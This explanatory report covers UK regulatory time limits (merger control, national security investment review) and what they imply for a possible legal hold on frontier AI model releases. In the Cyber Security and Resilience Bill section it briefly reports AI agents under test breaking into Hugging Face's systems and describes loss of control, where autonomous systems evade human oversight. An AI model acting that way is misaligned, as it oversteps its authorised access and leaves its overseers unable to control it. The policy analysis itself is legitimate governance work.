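# Time limits, stop-the-clock rules and deemed approval: how long a UK regulator could hold back a frontier AI model

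## What a regulatory hold is, and whether Britain can place one on an AI model

A regulatory hold is a legal bar on completing a deal or releasing a product while a public authority reviews it. British law contains many. A company that wants to take over a defence supplier, start a trial of a new drug or buy control of a bank must first apply and wait for a decision, and the law usually limits the wait. Parliament has created no such hold for the release of a general-purpose AI model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023, tests frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, but only by agreement with the companies that build them. In November 2026 a committee of MPs recommended a regulator with the power to delay or prohibit deployment. Whoever drafts that power will have to decide how long a delay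 can last and what happens if the regulator misses its deadline, and regulators in other fields already work under rules on both points.

### One filing, from start to finish

In this invented example, a firm may not sell a new product until a regulator approves it, and an Act gives the regulator 30 working days to decide. The dates are from the English calendar for 2027.

The firm sends in its papers on Monday 1 March. The regulator checks them for gaps and accepts the filing as complete on Monday 8 March. Acceptance is the *starting event* for the *review clock*, the period that the law gives a regulator to decide. The clock runs from the next day. The *hold* is already in place before then, so the firm cannot sell on 2 March either, but that first week of waiting does not count towards the review period.

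On 22 March, ten working days in, the regulator asks for more test data. This Act has a *stop-the-clock rule*, under which days do not count while the regulator waits for information. The firm answers on 6 April, and the count resumes the next morning at day eleven. The pause moves the 30-day deadline from 21 April to 5 May.

Late in April the regulator realises that it will not finish on time and asks the firm for ten more working days. Under the Act this would be an *agreed extension*, extra time that the regulator may take only if the reviewed party consents. A firm in this position often has good reason to agree, because a regulator short of time may refuse the application. This firm declines, and the regulator announces its decision on 12 May, a week late.

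The firm's position during that week depends on what the Act says happens when the regulator misses the deadline. Under a rule of *deemed approval*, the regulator's silence counts as consent, and the firm could have started selling on 6 May. Under *deemed refusal*, silence counts as a refusal, so the product stays off the market but the firm can appeal at once. If the Act has neither rule, the hold continues and the firm has no decision to appeal, but it may be able to ask a court to order the regulator to make one.

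The Act in this story set no *longstop*, which is a final date that no pause or extension can move. If it had set one at 1 June, the firm would have known in March the latest day it could expect an answer. Without one, the regulator could have asked a second question in April and a third in May, stopping the clock each time. Even without those further questions, the firm waited 49 working days from filing to decision, when the Act's limit was 30.

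### Four choices in the design of a clock

The Acts that create holds differ in what starts the clock, what pauses it, whether there is a longstop (a final deadline) and what happens if the regulator doesn't decide in time. Each of these rules shifts power between the regulator and the firm, and its effect depends on the others.

If the clock starts when a firm files its application, the firm can submit an incomplete one and use up the regulator's time while officials chase the missing pages. If it starts when the regulator accepts the application, the regulator can relieve pressure on itself by delaying acceptance. Pauses raise a similar problem, because a short time limit that the regulator can pause whenever it likes can produce a longer wait than a long one it cannot pause.

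A longstop protects the firm strongly if its application is deemed approved when the date passes. But this also rewards the firm for answering questions slowly, since each day of delay brings it closer to an approval that nobody has given. If the application is instead deemed refused, the firm has a reason to hurry, and the regulator loses little by letting the date pass, apart from the trouble of an appeal.

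The length of a hold also depends on whether it is counted in calendar days or working days. A *working day* is a day other than a weekend or a bank holiday, and each Act has its own definition. A calendar week has at most five working days, so a period in working days is at least two-fifths longer than the same number of calendar days. In the invented case, 30 calendar days from acceptance would have ended on 7 April. Thirty working days, with no pause, end two weeks later, on 21 April, because six weekends and two Easter bank holidays don't count. A 30-working-day review is therefore longer than a 40-calendar-day one. Converting both periods to weeks is a safe way to compare them.

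### Testing by agreement

AISI faces no time limit because it has no power to hold back a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, describes AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise which is not a regulator. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act when AISI and the developer disagree about its safety. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar view in September, finding that regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor stop the release of one that poses unacceptable risks. Access can also fail for reasons outside Britain. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*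 recounts how President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep their latest models from British testers until American labs had done their own tests. Ministers have since had that block lifted.

Britain instead has a set of promises from AI companies. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish news report, describes what representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee they would do if AISI or the intelligence services warned them about a model. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would look into the warning immediately and could halt training or deployment, or decide against release. Lord Booth Smith, for Anthropic, said the company would withdraw a model if one of the agencies produced convincing evidence of danger. Both added that their control is limited because other companies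 sometimes host the models on their own infrastructure.

These undertakings place the burden of proof on the agency, whereas a hold makes the firm wait until the regulator has decided. The company releases the model on its own timetable unless an agency can show that it is dangerous, and the company judges whether the evidence is good enough. An AISI team that needed another fortnight to finish its tests would have no right to delay the release.

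Ministers have mostly relied on persuasion. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would consider compulsory testing before deployment if it came to seem necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In an October speech, summarised in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he told developers they should "not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, but a developer that ignored him would not have broken the law.

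### What the MPs recommended

The Committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new statutory regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, the regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. AISI would keep doing the technical work and supply evidence, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce those decisions.

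A hold would require closing two of the ten gaps that the Committee identifies: developers have no duty to submit safety evidence to an independent assessor before release, and there is no power to stop a release. If an Act created only the filing duty, a developer could start selling a model while officials were still reviewing the evidence. The regulator would have to find out about launches for itself, perhaps from the company's announcement, if it had the power to stop a release but developers had no duty to file. If an Act created both, the filing would be a natural point at which to start the clock, and the regulator could then hold the model back by delaying its release.

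SCL's summary of the recommendations gives no length for a delay and no default outcome if a regulator fails to decide. A summary could easily omit such details, so this is weak evidence about the Committee's own position. The deadlines SCL reports are for ministers, who should legislate in the next session and publish their objectives for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency within three months.

Some of the Committee's other recommendations still affect the clock. The Committee wants a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger a fresh assessment. Developers update their models constantly, and each material update could restart the clock, so the definition of "material" would matter a great deal. The Committee also says that firms and the public should know what right of challenge exists. That right is worth much more to a firm still waiting after the deadline if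 the regulator's silence counts as a decision. The Committee treats models whose release nobody can reverse as a separate problem. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numerical values that make it work, others can copy them freely, so a regulator that changed its mind after a deemed approval could not undo the release.

None of this binds the government, which by convention has about two months to reply to a select committee. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and the Committee describes them as beyond Britain's jurisdiction, so in practice a British hold would be a ban on offering the model in Britain.

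### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the only government legislation on AI risk now moving through Parliament. It updates 2018 regulations that set security and reporting duties for operators of essential services such as energy, water and health. When introduced in November 2025, it had little to do with AI models. According to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025), its strongest power lets a minister instruct regulators and the organisations they supervise to take specific, proportionate measures against a credible cyber threat to national security, such as monitoring a network more closely. In February 2026 the minister in charge rejected amendments on AI, arguing that the Bill was "technology-agnostic" (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, a record of the committee debate).

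That position weakened over the summer, after AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. By 4 September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). In a more cautious statement on 12 October, the government promised to "explore" strengthening the Bill against loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

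A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as much broader. In Smith's reading, an energy company's use of a model could bring the model's developer within the Bill as a "critical supplier", wherever it is based, and ministers could then inspect the developer, test its platforms, make it test its models and punish it for refusing. She objects that Britain depends on foreign models and already gets some of them late, citing Centre for the Governance of AI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US.

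*Cyber security*, an opinion piece Miller wrote after MPs had debated the clause, supports the narrower reading. He describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to provide one in writing. Miller's company monitors its own AI agents and he wants the law to go further, so he had no motive to make the clause sound weak. Smith wrote before the debate and was arguing for more scrutiny of the clause. The two readings are also partly compatible, since a power triggered by an incident could still reach a developer in California.

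The disagreement matters less than it seems to the question of a hold, because a model can stay on sale throughout inspection, testing and penalties. A duty to test becomes a hold only if the developer must wait for the result, and neither Smith nor Miller describes such a rule. The clause probably does not allow one. Secondary legislation could specify who must hand over what, and ministers might use the separate national security power to tell a hospital or a grid operator to stop using a particular model. That would restrict one customer after a threat had appeared, and everyone else could still use the model.

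Another part of the Bill comes closer to a true hold. Lord Holmes, a peer who has tabled dozens of his own amendments, says in Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* that government amendments would let ministers set up a referral scheme that could require companies to submit technology procurement contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. These contracts would be on hold until cleared, which raises the same questions about when the clock starts, what pauses it and what happens if the Cabinet Office doesn't reply. But the hold would apply only to the purchase, and the seller could still release the product to others.

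Backbenchers and peers have proposed blunter powers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an emergency power to switch off data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge the order in the High Court, and a data centre could restart only after taking measures to reduce the risk, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar switch in the Lords. The government resisted it, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", as Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* reports. Sobel also introduced a private member's bill in September that would ban artificial superintelligence outright, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Neither an off-switch nor a ban needs the review clock that a release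 hold would, because an off-switch acts on a system that is already running and a ban doesn't end with a review.

The Bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026, as far as public reports show. The Commons passed it on 16 June and the Lords examined it in committee on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The Lords then added the AI clause. Because the Bill began in the Commons, it had to return there for MPs to accept or reject the Lords' changes. MPs debated it in late November, apparently on the 24th.

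## Merger reviews by the Competition and Markets Authority

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is Britain's competition regulator. If a merger is likely to cause a substantial lessening of competition, the CMA can block it or order the buyer to sell what it has already bought. Its merger powers and most of its deadlines come from the Enterprise Act 2002. At two points in the process, the CMA loses the power to act against the deal if it misses its deadline.

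British merger control is voluntary. Firms can complete a merger without telling the CMA, and they then run the risk that it investigates and makes them undo the deal. Buyers in large deals often prefer certainty and make their contract conditional on clearance, so they wait for the CMA even when no law makes them. A review has up to five stages, with these limits:

| Stage | Time limit | Extra time the CMA can take by itself | Automatic bar on completion |
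|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-notification | None | Not applicable | No |
| Phase 1 | 40 working days | 20 working days, in public interest cases only | No |
| Undertakings instead of Phase 2 | 50 working days from the Phase 1 decision | 40 working days | No |
| Phase 2 | 24 weeks | 8 weeks, or 11 in fast-track cases | Yes |
| Remedies | 12 weeks from the Phase 2 report | 6 weeks | Continues from Phase 2 |

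### Before the clock starts

A firm that wants clearance usually begins by sending the CMA a draft merger notice. Case officers ask questions about it, and the firm may revise it several times before submitting a final version. No statute limits how long this stage, called pre-notification, can last. In 2025 the CMA set itself a target of 40 working days for it, compared with a previous average of about 65, but missing the target has no legal effect on the deal or on the CMA.

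Under section 34ZA of the Enterprise Act 2002, the Phase 1 clock starts on the first working day after the CMA tells the firm that its merger notice is satisfactory. If the CMA is investigating a deal that nobody has notified, the clock starts on the first working day after it tells the firms that it has enough information to begin. Either way, the CMA controls the event that starts the clock. If pre-notification takes exactly the target time of 40 working days, the firm will have waited that long before the 40-working-day Phase 1 review begins.

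The CMA can send a completed merger to Phase 2 only within four months of completion, or within four months of the material facts becoming public or reaching the CMA, if that is later. Planned mergers have no such limit. Time spent on preliminary questions counts towards the four months, so the CMA has more reason to hurry when a merger is already complete. Section 25 lets the CMA and the firms agree to extend the limit once, by up to 20 working days. The CMA can also extend it on its own while it is negotiating undertakings or waiting for information that a firm has failed to supply.

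### Phase 1 and the offer of undertakings

In Phase 1 the CMA decides whether to refer the merger for an in-depth investigation. The threshold is low, since the CMA must refer if it believes that "it is or may be the case" that the deal would substantially lessen competition. It can still decline if the market is too small to justify the effort or if benefits to customers outweigh the harm.

The limit of 40 working days is hard to extend. According to the official notes to the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, which introduced the limit, Phase 1 has no extension for "special reasons", unlike Phase 2. The CMA can add up to 20 working days, once, if a minister has intervened on public interest grounds. Ministers can shorten the 40-working-day limit by order, but not lengthen it. The same applies to the basic limits and the special-reasons extensions at most later stages, so a government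 that wants to give the CMA more time generally needs a new Act.

If the CMA finds a problem in Phase 1, the firms can try to avoid Phase 2 by offering *undertakings*, which are binding promises such as selling one of two overlapping businesses. The Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 added the timetable for this, and its periods all run from the day after the firms receive the CMA's Phase 1 decision. The firms have five working days to make an offer. By the tenth working day, the CMA must decide whether there are reasonable grounds for thinking it might accept the offer or a modified version of it. If so, it has until the fiftieth working day to accept or reject, and it can add up to 40 more working days for special reasons. According to the official notes, the CMA is expected to use the extra time mainly where it wants a suitable buyer to commit to the divested business before it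 accepts the undertakings.

The first deadlines are very short. If a firm makes its offer on day three, the CMA has seven working days for a first look. The whole stage, however, can last 90 working days, more than twice as long as Phase 1.

### Phase 2 and remedies

At Phase 2, a new group of decision-makers takes over from the officials who ran Phase 1. The group must decide whether the merger is likely to substantially lessen competition, whereas the Phase 1 officials only had to find that it might. Section 39 gives the group 24 weeks from the date of the reference to publish its report. It can extend this deadline once, by up to eight weeks, if it has special reasons.

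Since January 2025, firms that expect a Phase 2 investigation have been able to ask for a fast-track reference at any time before Phase 1 ends, even during pre-notification. The CMA can agree without first finding that the deal may harm competition. The special-reasons extension in these cases is up to 11 weeks, presumably because the group may have less Phase 1 work to build on. The firms save up to eight weeks of Phase 1 but risk up to three more in Phase 2.

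The CMA can also stop the clock for up to three weeks if it reasonably believes that the firms might abandon the deal. One of the firms must ask for this within three weeks of the reference, and the merger must not yet have completed. According to the official notes, the pause is meant to avoid wasted work for the CMA, and for the merging firms and third parties who would otherwise have to answer its questions.

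If the report finds against the merger, the CMA has 12 weeks from publication to put remedies in place, by accepting final undertakings or making an order. It can extend this by up to six weeks for special reasons. A planned merger that goes through Phase 1, an extended Phase 2 and an extended remedies period can therefore take 58 weeks, not counting pre-notification, any time spent on undertakings after Phase 1, and any pause or agreed extension.

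### When the law stops a deal from closing

The automatic hold begins only at the reference to Phase 2. For a planned merger, section 78 then forbids the merging firms and their associates to acquire shares in each other's companies without the CMA's consent. This applies until the reference is "finally determined", unless the CMA has already put an order or interim undertakings in place, which then govern the firms' conduct instead. Because the prohibition covers only shares, the CMA would need to make an order to stop a buyer from acquiring a business's staff, contracts and equipment directly.

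Section 77 of the Enterprise Act 2002 covers mergers that have already happened. Once the CMA refers one, the firms cannot finish any outstanding part of the transaction, make further arrangements that follow from it or transfer control of the businesses, unless the CMA consents. They can still take steps to reverse the merger. Both sections apply outside Britain only to UK nationals, UK companies and people who carry on business in the UK.

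Before Phase 2, the CMA must impose any hold itself. It can make an *initial enforcement order*, which typically requires the two businesses to stay separate while it investigates. It uses these orders mainly for completed mergers, and firms can usually complete a planned merger during Phase 1 if they accept the risk.

That arrangement is tolerable because the CMA can undo most mergers, though at some cost, for example by making the buyer sell a factory or a chain of shops. A regulator could use the same design for an AI model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer could withdraw it. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are released, so the hold would have to apply before release.

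The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 created a separate and much shorter hold for firms with *strategic market status*, which the CMA gives to companies with entrenched power in a digital activity. Google and Apple received it in October 2025. These firms must report certain large share purchases and joint ventures in advance. They cannot complete the deal until five working days have passed, counted from the first working day after the CMA accepts the report. The wait gives the CMA time to decide whether to open an investigation or make an order, though the CMA can still investigate after it ends.

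### Stopping the clock

Section 109 of the Enterprise Act lets the CMA send a notice requiring a person to produce documents, supply information or appear as a witness. If one of the merging firms fails to comply, the CMA can stop the clock by extending its own deadline until it has what it asked for. It can do this in Phase 1, while it considers undertakings, in Phase 2 and in the remedies period.

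A section 109 request does not stop the review clock, unlike the regulator's question in the previous section's invented example. The CMA sets a deadline for the answer, and the clock keeps running while the firm prepares it. The CMA can pause the clock only if the firm misses the deadline or gives an incomplete answer, so a request made late in Phase 1 gives the CMA no extra days if the firm answers fully and on time.

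The CMA can use the extension whether or not the firm had a reasonable excuse for missing the date. A company that misses it because a supplier lost its records faces the same delay as one that is stalling. An excuse does matter for fines, because the CMA can fine someone for failing to comply only if they had no reasonable excuse. Under the extension rule, the CMA doesn't have to argue about blame in the middle of a short review, and it keeps the same number of working days with the evidence in hand.

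The pause has no maximum length. It ends when the firm has supplied the information "to the satisfaction of the CMA", or earlier if the CMA cancels it. The CMA can pause the clock more than once, but it cannot count the same days twice when two pauses overlap. A firm that never answers can therefore extend the Phase 1, Phase 2 and remedies limits indefinitely. The CMA must publish each of these extensions before it takes effect, so outsiders can see how often it stops the clock.

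A failure to comply with a section 109 notice stops the clock only if it is by the merging firms, anyone who owns or controls them, or their officers, employees or agents. "Control" includes the ability to influence a company's policy materially without owning a controlling stake. If an independent customer or rival ignores a notice, the clock keeps running and the CMA has to manage without the answer. An AI model regulator with the same rule would have trouble if it depended on evidence from an independent cloud provider or an outside testing company, because their delays would not stop the clock.

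### Extensions by agreement

Since 1 January 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the CMA and the merging firms to extend Phase 2 by agreement. They had no general way to do this before. Both sides must agree to the extension and its length. There is no maximum, and they can agree to end the extension early. They can also combine it with a special-reasons extension or a section 109 pause.

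A firm might agree to an extension so that the British review finishes at the same time as an American or European one, which would let it offer a single set of remedies. It may also think that, with more time, the CMA will accept a compromise it would otherwise reject. The CMA cannot impose the extension, though the risk of an adverse report gives it some leverage. The firm's strongest reason to refuse is that financing can expire and a takeover contract usually has its own end date.

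In Phase 1, a firm and the CMA cannot agree to extend the 40 working days, even if both want another week to settle a simple problem. They can discuss such problems during pre-notification instead, which helps to explain why that stage grew so long.

### What a missed deadline costs

The Enterprise Act contains no general rule about lateness. The effect depends on the stage.

At Phase 1, sections 22 and 33 prohibit the CMA from referring a completed or planned merger if the 40 working days, with any extensions, have expired without a decision on whether to refer. The fast track does not avoid this prohibition, because the firms must request a fast-track reference before the period ends and the CMA cannot accept the request if it is already out of time. As worded, the prohibition depends on when the CMA makes its decision. Section 34ZA also requires the CMA to notify the firms within the period,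 but a decision made on day 40 and sent on day 41 would not trigger the prohibition.

When the CMA loses the power to refer a merger, the result is very close to deemed approval. The firms can close their deal, and the CMA can no longer open the investigation that would lead to a prohibition, but the firms have no clearance decision to show a lender or a foreign regulator. Under Article 10(6) of the EU Merger Regulation, by contrast, a merger counts as cleared if the European Commission fails to decide in time.

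By the undertakings stage, the CMA has decided, within its 40 days, that it would refer the merger unless the firms offered a solution. Section 34ZA preserves its power to refer if the firms offer no undertakings or the CMA accepts none. The timetable for undertakings has no penalty like the one in Phase 1, so on the wording the CMA could probably still refer a planned merger after its fiftieth working day. For a completed merger, it would also have to meet the four-month limit.

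At Phase 2, a late report leaves the CMA with no basis under section 41 for imposing remedies, however strong its findings. That section requires the CMA to act against a merger, but only where it has published a report "within the period permitted by section 39" and the report finds that the merger harms competition. The restrictions on share purchases and further integration also end if the deadline passes without a report, because the reference is then finally determined under section 79.

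On the text of the Act, the firms are worse off with a late remedy than with a late report, because a late report frees the merger and a late remedy prolongs the hold. Section 41A requires the CMA to finish within 12 weeks, or 18 with the extension, but sections 41 and 41A do not cancel its duty to act after that time. A court could order the CMA to finish, and might have to decide whether a late order by the CMA was valid. Meanwhile, the reference is not finally determined, because the CMA has not settled what to do about the harm it found.

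The Phase 1 rule creates an incentive to refer. An official who is unsure on day 39 can let the period expire and lose the case, or refer on the ground that harm "may" result. Referral is lawful on fairly weak evidence and gives the authority at least 24 more weeks. The burden falls mostly on the firms, which face a longer investigation and an automatic hold. An AI model regulator that lost its power at the end of a first review would be under similar pressure to send doubtful models to a second, at least if the test for doing so was equally low.

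### Fifteen months on Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA's review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows that the statutory time limits can cover only a small part of a case. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and supplied most of its computing power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days with Microsoft's support. On 8 December the CMA asked for comments on whether the partnership, including recent events, had created a merger that it could review. The comment period closed on 3 January 2024.

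The CMA can invite comments on a deal before it decides whether to open a formal investigation, and the invitation does not start the Phase 1 clock. The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and announced on 5 March 2025, almost 15 months later, that the partnership did not qualify for review.

The decision came 312 working days after the invitation, counted by the Phase 1 definition of a working day. The statutory limit for Phase 1, without pauses, is 40 working days. Even allowing for a full Phase 1 in that time, about 270 working days remain, nearly seven times the limit.

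The delay concerned jurisdiction. Under section 26 of the Enterprise Act, one company can be treated as controlling another if it can materially influence the other's policy, and a move from material influence to actual control of policy can count as a new merger. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but concluded that it had not since gained actual control. The CMA therefore never ruled on whether the partnership harmed competition. The relationship it was assessing also changed during the review, as OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft for computing power early in 2025.

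The four-month limit for completed mergers probably gave the companies little protection. The four months can start only when the material facts are public or the CMA has notice of them, and much of the companies' agreement was confidential.

No automatic hold applied, because the CMA never made a reference. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 during the review, and its partnership with Microsoft continued. The main harm to the companies was uncertainty. If the law had barred OpenAI from releasing anything until the CMA finished, the lack of a time limit would have mattered far more. A 40-day limit that started only after the preliminary questions were settled would not have solved the problem. A regime for holding back models would also need a time limit for deciding whether a model falls within it.

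### The reforms proposed in 2026

The UK government's *Refining our competition regime*, a consultation published in January 2026, proposed two changes to merger time limits, one of which concerns undertakings offered after Phase 1. According to Mondaq's *UK government consults on proposals to improve the mergers and markets regimes*, the CMA would have up to 20 working days for its first look at an offer, instead of up to 10. The firms would still have to make their offer by the fifth working day, but the CMA could give them another five working days to improve it if there was a reasonable prospect of a solution. Ministers cannot make this change by order, because under the 2013 Act they can only shorten the 10 days. If the overall limit of 50 working days stays the same, the reform would allow more time at the start of the stage without making the whole stage longer.

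The other change would pause statutory time limits over Christmas. A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda* calls this a welcome move. Limits set in working days already exclude Christmas Day and the bank holidays. The Phase 2 and remedies limits are set in weeks and include those days, so the pause would affect them more.

The government also proposed replacing the independent groups that decide Phase 2 cases with sub-committees of the CMA's board, and clarifying the tests for which deals the CMA can review. The CMA welcomed the package as a set of refinements and argued that broader changes were unnecessary and could create uncertainty. Neither time-limit proposal would put a statutory limit on pre-notification. For a case like Microsoft and OpenAI, clearer jurisdiction tests would probably save more time than either proposal.

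On 13 May 2026 the government confirmed it would introduce a Competition Reform Bill. Menon (2026), in *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill*, reported that the Bill would give firms and the CMA more time early in an investigation to agree solutions, and that the final details would follow from the consultation. Paul, Weiss, in *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*, had expected most of the major changes to take effect no earlier than the end of 2026. As far as public reports show, Parliament has not enacted the Bill, and the limits in the table above still apply.

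## National security reviews of investments

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a minister decides whether a takeover that might threaten national security can go ahead. The Act applies to anyone, including British buyers, who gains control of a company or asset with a link to Britain. Assets can be software, algorithms or source code, so the sale of an AI model's code could fall within the Act. A developer that releases its own model acquires nothing, so ministers cannot use the Act to delay the release.

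In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, buyers must notify the government before they take a stake of more than 25% in a company. Notification is voluntary for other deals. The government's Investment Security Unit handles the notifications. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *NSI Act annual report 2025-26*, the government announced in July 2026 that the unit would move from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, whose Secretary of State would then take the decisions.

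A notifiable deal is automatically on hold until the minister approves it. If the buyer completes it without approval, the deal is void under section 13, which means it has no legal effect. The buyer also commits an offence that carries up to five years in prison. The minister can instead fine a business up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Other deals have no automatic hold, but once a full assessment is open, the minister can make an interim order that stops the parties from completing.

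### The clocks in sequence

After receiving a mandatory notification, the minister must decide "as soon as reasonably practicable" whether to accept it, but there is no limit in days. The minister can reject a notification that is on the wrong form or contains too little information.

Acceptance starts a first review of 30 working days. By the end of it, the minister must clear the deal or *call it in*, which opens a full assessment. The assessment has an initial period of 30 working days, and the minister can add 45 more by giving notice before the initial period ends. After that, the minister and the buyer can agree in writing to a *voluntary period* of any length, and can later agree to more.

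| Period | Working days | Running total | What the minister needs in order to start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | No limit | None | A notification |
| First review | 30 | 30 | A complete notification |
| Initial period | 30 | 60 | Reasonable suspicion that the deal may create a risk |
| Additional period | 45 | 105 | Reasonable belief that there is or would be a risk |
| Voluntary period | As agreed | No maximum | A finding that the risk is more likely than not, and the buyer's agreement |

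The three fixed periods add up to 105 working days, or 21 weeks. The strict maximum is 104 working days, because if the call-in comes on the last day of the first review, that day is also the first day of the initial period. Without extensions, the CMA's Phase 1 and Phase 2 add up to 32 weeks.

The minister can also call in a completed deal that nobody notified. The minister must do so within six months of becoming aware of the deal and within five years of its completion, though the five-year limit does not apply to void deals. The minister can call in each deal only once, unless false or misleading information affected an earlier decision.

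### A test that rises with each extension

The minister needs stronger grounds to take more time. To call in a deal, the minister needs only a reasonable suspicion that it "may give rise to a risk to national security". To add the 45 days, the minister must reasonably believe that a risk "has arisen" or "would arise", and must reasonably consider that the assessment needs the extra time. For a voluntary period, the minister must be "satisfied, on the balance of probabilities" that the risk exists or would exist.

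The last of these is also the test for a *final order*, which blocks a deal or attaches conditions to it. The minister has therefore already found a risk by the time a voluntary period begins, and may use the extra time only to consider whether to make an order and what to put in it.

The rising test protects buyers from a long wait based on suspicion alone. If the minister still only suspects a risk on day 30, the minister cannot use the additional period and must clear the deal. An AI regulator with the same rule could hold a model briefly on suspicion, but would need evidence of danger to hold it for longer. This is a problem when the regulator needs more time because its evidence is incomplete.

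The minister can also gain time by pausing the assessment clock. The clock stops when officials send an *information notice*, which requires someone to supply information, or an *attendance notice*, which requires someone to give evidence in person. The request must be proportionate, but the minister does not need to believe that a risk exists, so a pause is easier to justify than an extension.

### Which days stop counting

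Section 24 pauses the count from the day the minister tells the parties about the notice until the day the minister confirms that the recipient has complied. If the recipient does not comply, the minister must instead confirm that the time for answering has passed. The first and last days of the pause are both excluded, and the count resumes on the next working day.

Suppose the minister calls in a deal on Monday 6 September 2027. The initial period would end on Friday 15 October. On 20 September, after ten working days, the minister tells the parties about an information notice. The buyer answers on 29 September, and the minister confirms on Monday 4 October that the answer is complete. The eleven working days from 20 September to 4 October do not count, so the clock resumes on 5 October at day eleven and the deadline moves to 1 November. Three of those eleven days came after the buyer had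 answered, while officials were checking the answer.

Section 24 stops the clock more easily than the CMA's rule, which does so only when one of the merging firms answers late or incompletely. Under section 24, the review is delayed even if the buyer answers promptly. The section also covers notices to people outside the deal, so a question to a customer or a rival appears to stop the clock as well. But a buyer cannot stop the clock indefinitely by refusing to answer, because the minister must restart it as soon as practicable after the deadline for answering.

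Section 24 does not apply to the first review, so the minister has 30 working days to clear a deal or call it in, even if questions remain open. After a call-in, the Act does not limit the number of notices.

### Pressure behind the voluntary period

A buyer can refuse a voluntary period, but the minister must then decide by the end of the additional period, having already found that the deal probably poses a national security risk. If officials have not worked out suitable conditions by then, the minister may see prohibition as the only safe order. A buyer who expects this has a strong reason to agree to the voluntary period.

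The minister cannot make a final order just to punish a refusal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the minister must first consider what the parties have said. A buyer who had offered workable conditions could ask a court to overturn a prohibition, but the case would take months and the buyer might lose the deal in the meantime, so most buyers would be safer agreeing.

Extra time can also help the buyer, because most final orders allow the deal to proceed on conditions that the parties have had a chance to discuss. Only the buyer has to agree to an extension, so a seller who wants a quick answer cannot veto it, even though the hold also affects the seller's company.

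Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) counts three uses of the voluntary period in the year to March 2026, one of which led to a final order, and two uses the year before. These numbers are too small to show how readily buyers agree to an extension, especially without a count of refusals. An AI developer might refuse more often than a company buyer, since a long extension could harm it almost as much as a ban if its model would soon be out of date.

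### If the minister misses a deadline

The Act has no deemed approval. Section 13 lists three ways to approve a notifiable deal: a notice of no further action after the first review, a final order, or a *final notification*, which clears the deal after a full assessment. Each requires the minister to act. If the deadline passes without a decision, the deal is still unapproved, and it is void if the buyer completes it.

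The Act also states no consequence if the minister misses a deadline. If the first review runs out without a decision, it is unclear whether the minister could still call in the deal on day 31. Unlike the Enterprise Act at Phase 1, the National Security and Investment Act does not expressly remove the power, and its six-month and five-year limits apply only to deals that have already happened. A court would have to decide whether the power survived, and courts do not always treat a missed deadline as ending a power.

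The position is a little clearer if the minister misses the deadline after a call-in. Section 26 allows the minister to make a final order "during the assessment period", so a late order would probably be invalid. The minister could not start again either, because each deal can be called in only once. The minister could then no longer block a notifiable deal or attach conditions to it, but the buyer still could not lawfully complete it. The buyer's best option would probably be to ask a court to order the minister to give a final notification, which is the only decision left.

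If the buyer completed the deal anyway, it would be void. Section 15 would then require the minister, within six months of learning about the deal, either to call it in or to validate it, which means treating it as approved. Since the minister would already have used the single call-in, validation appears to be the only choice. A lawyer could not recommend this route, because the buyer would have to commit an offence to use it.

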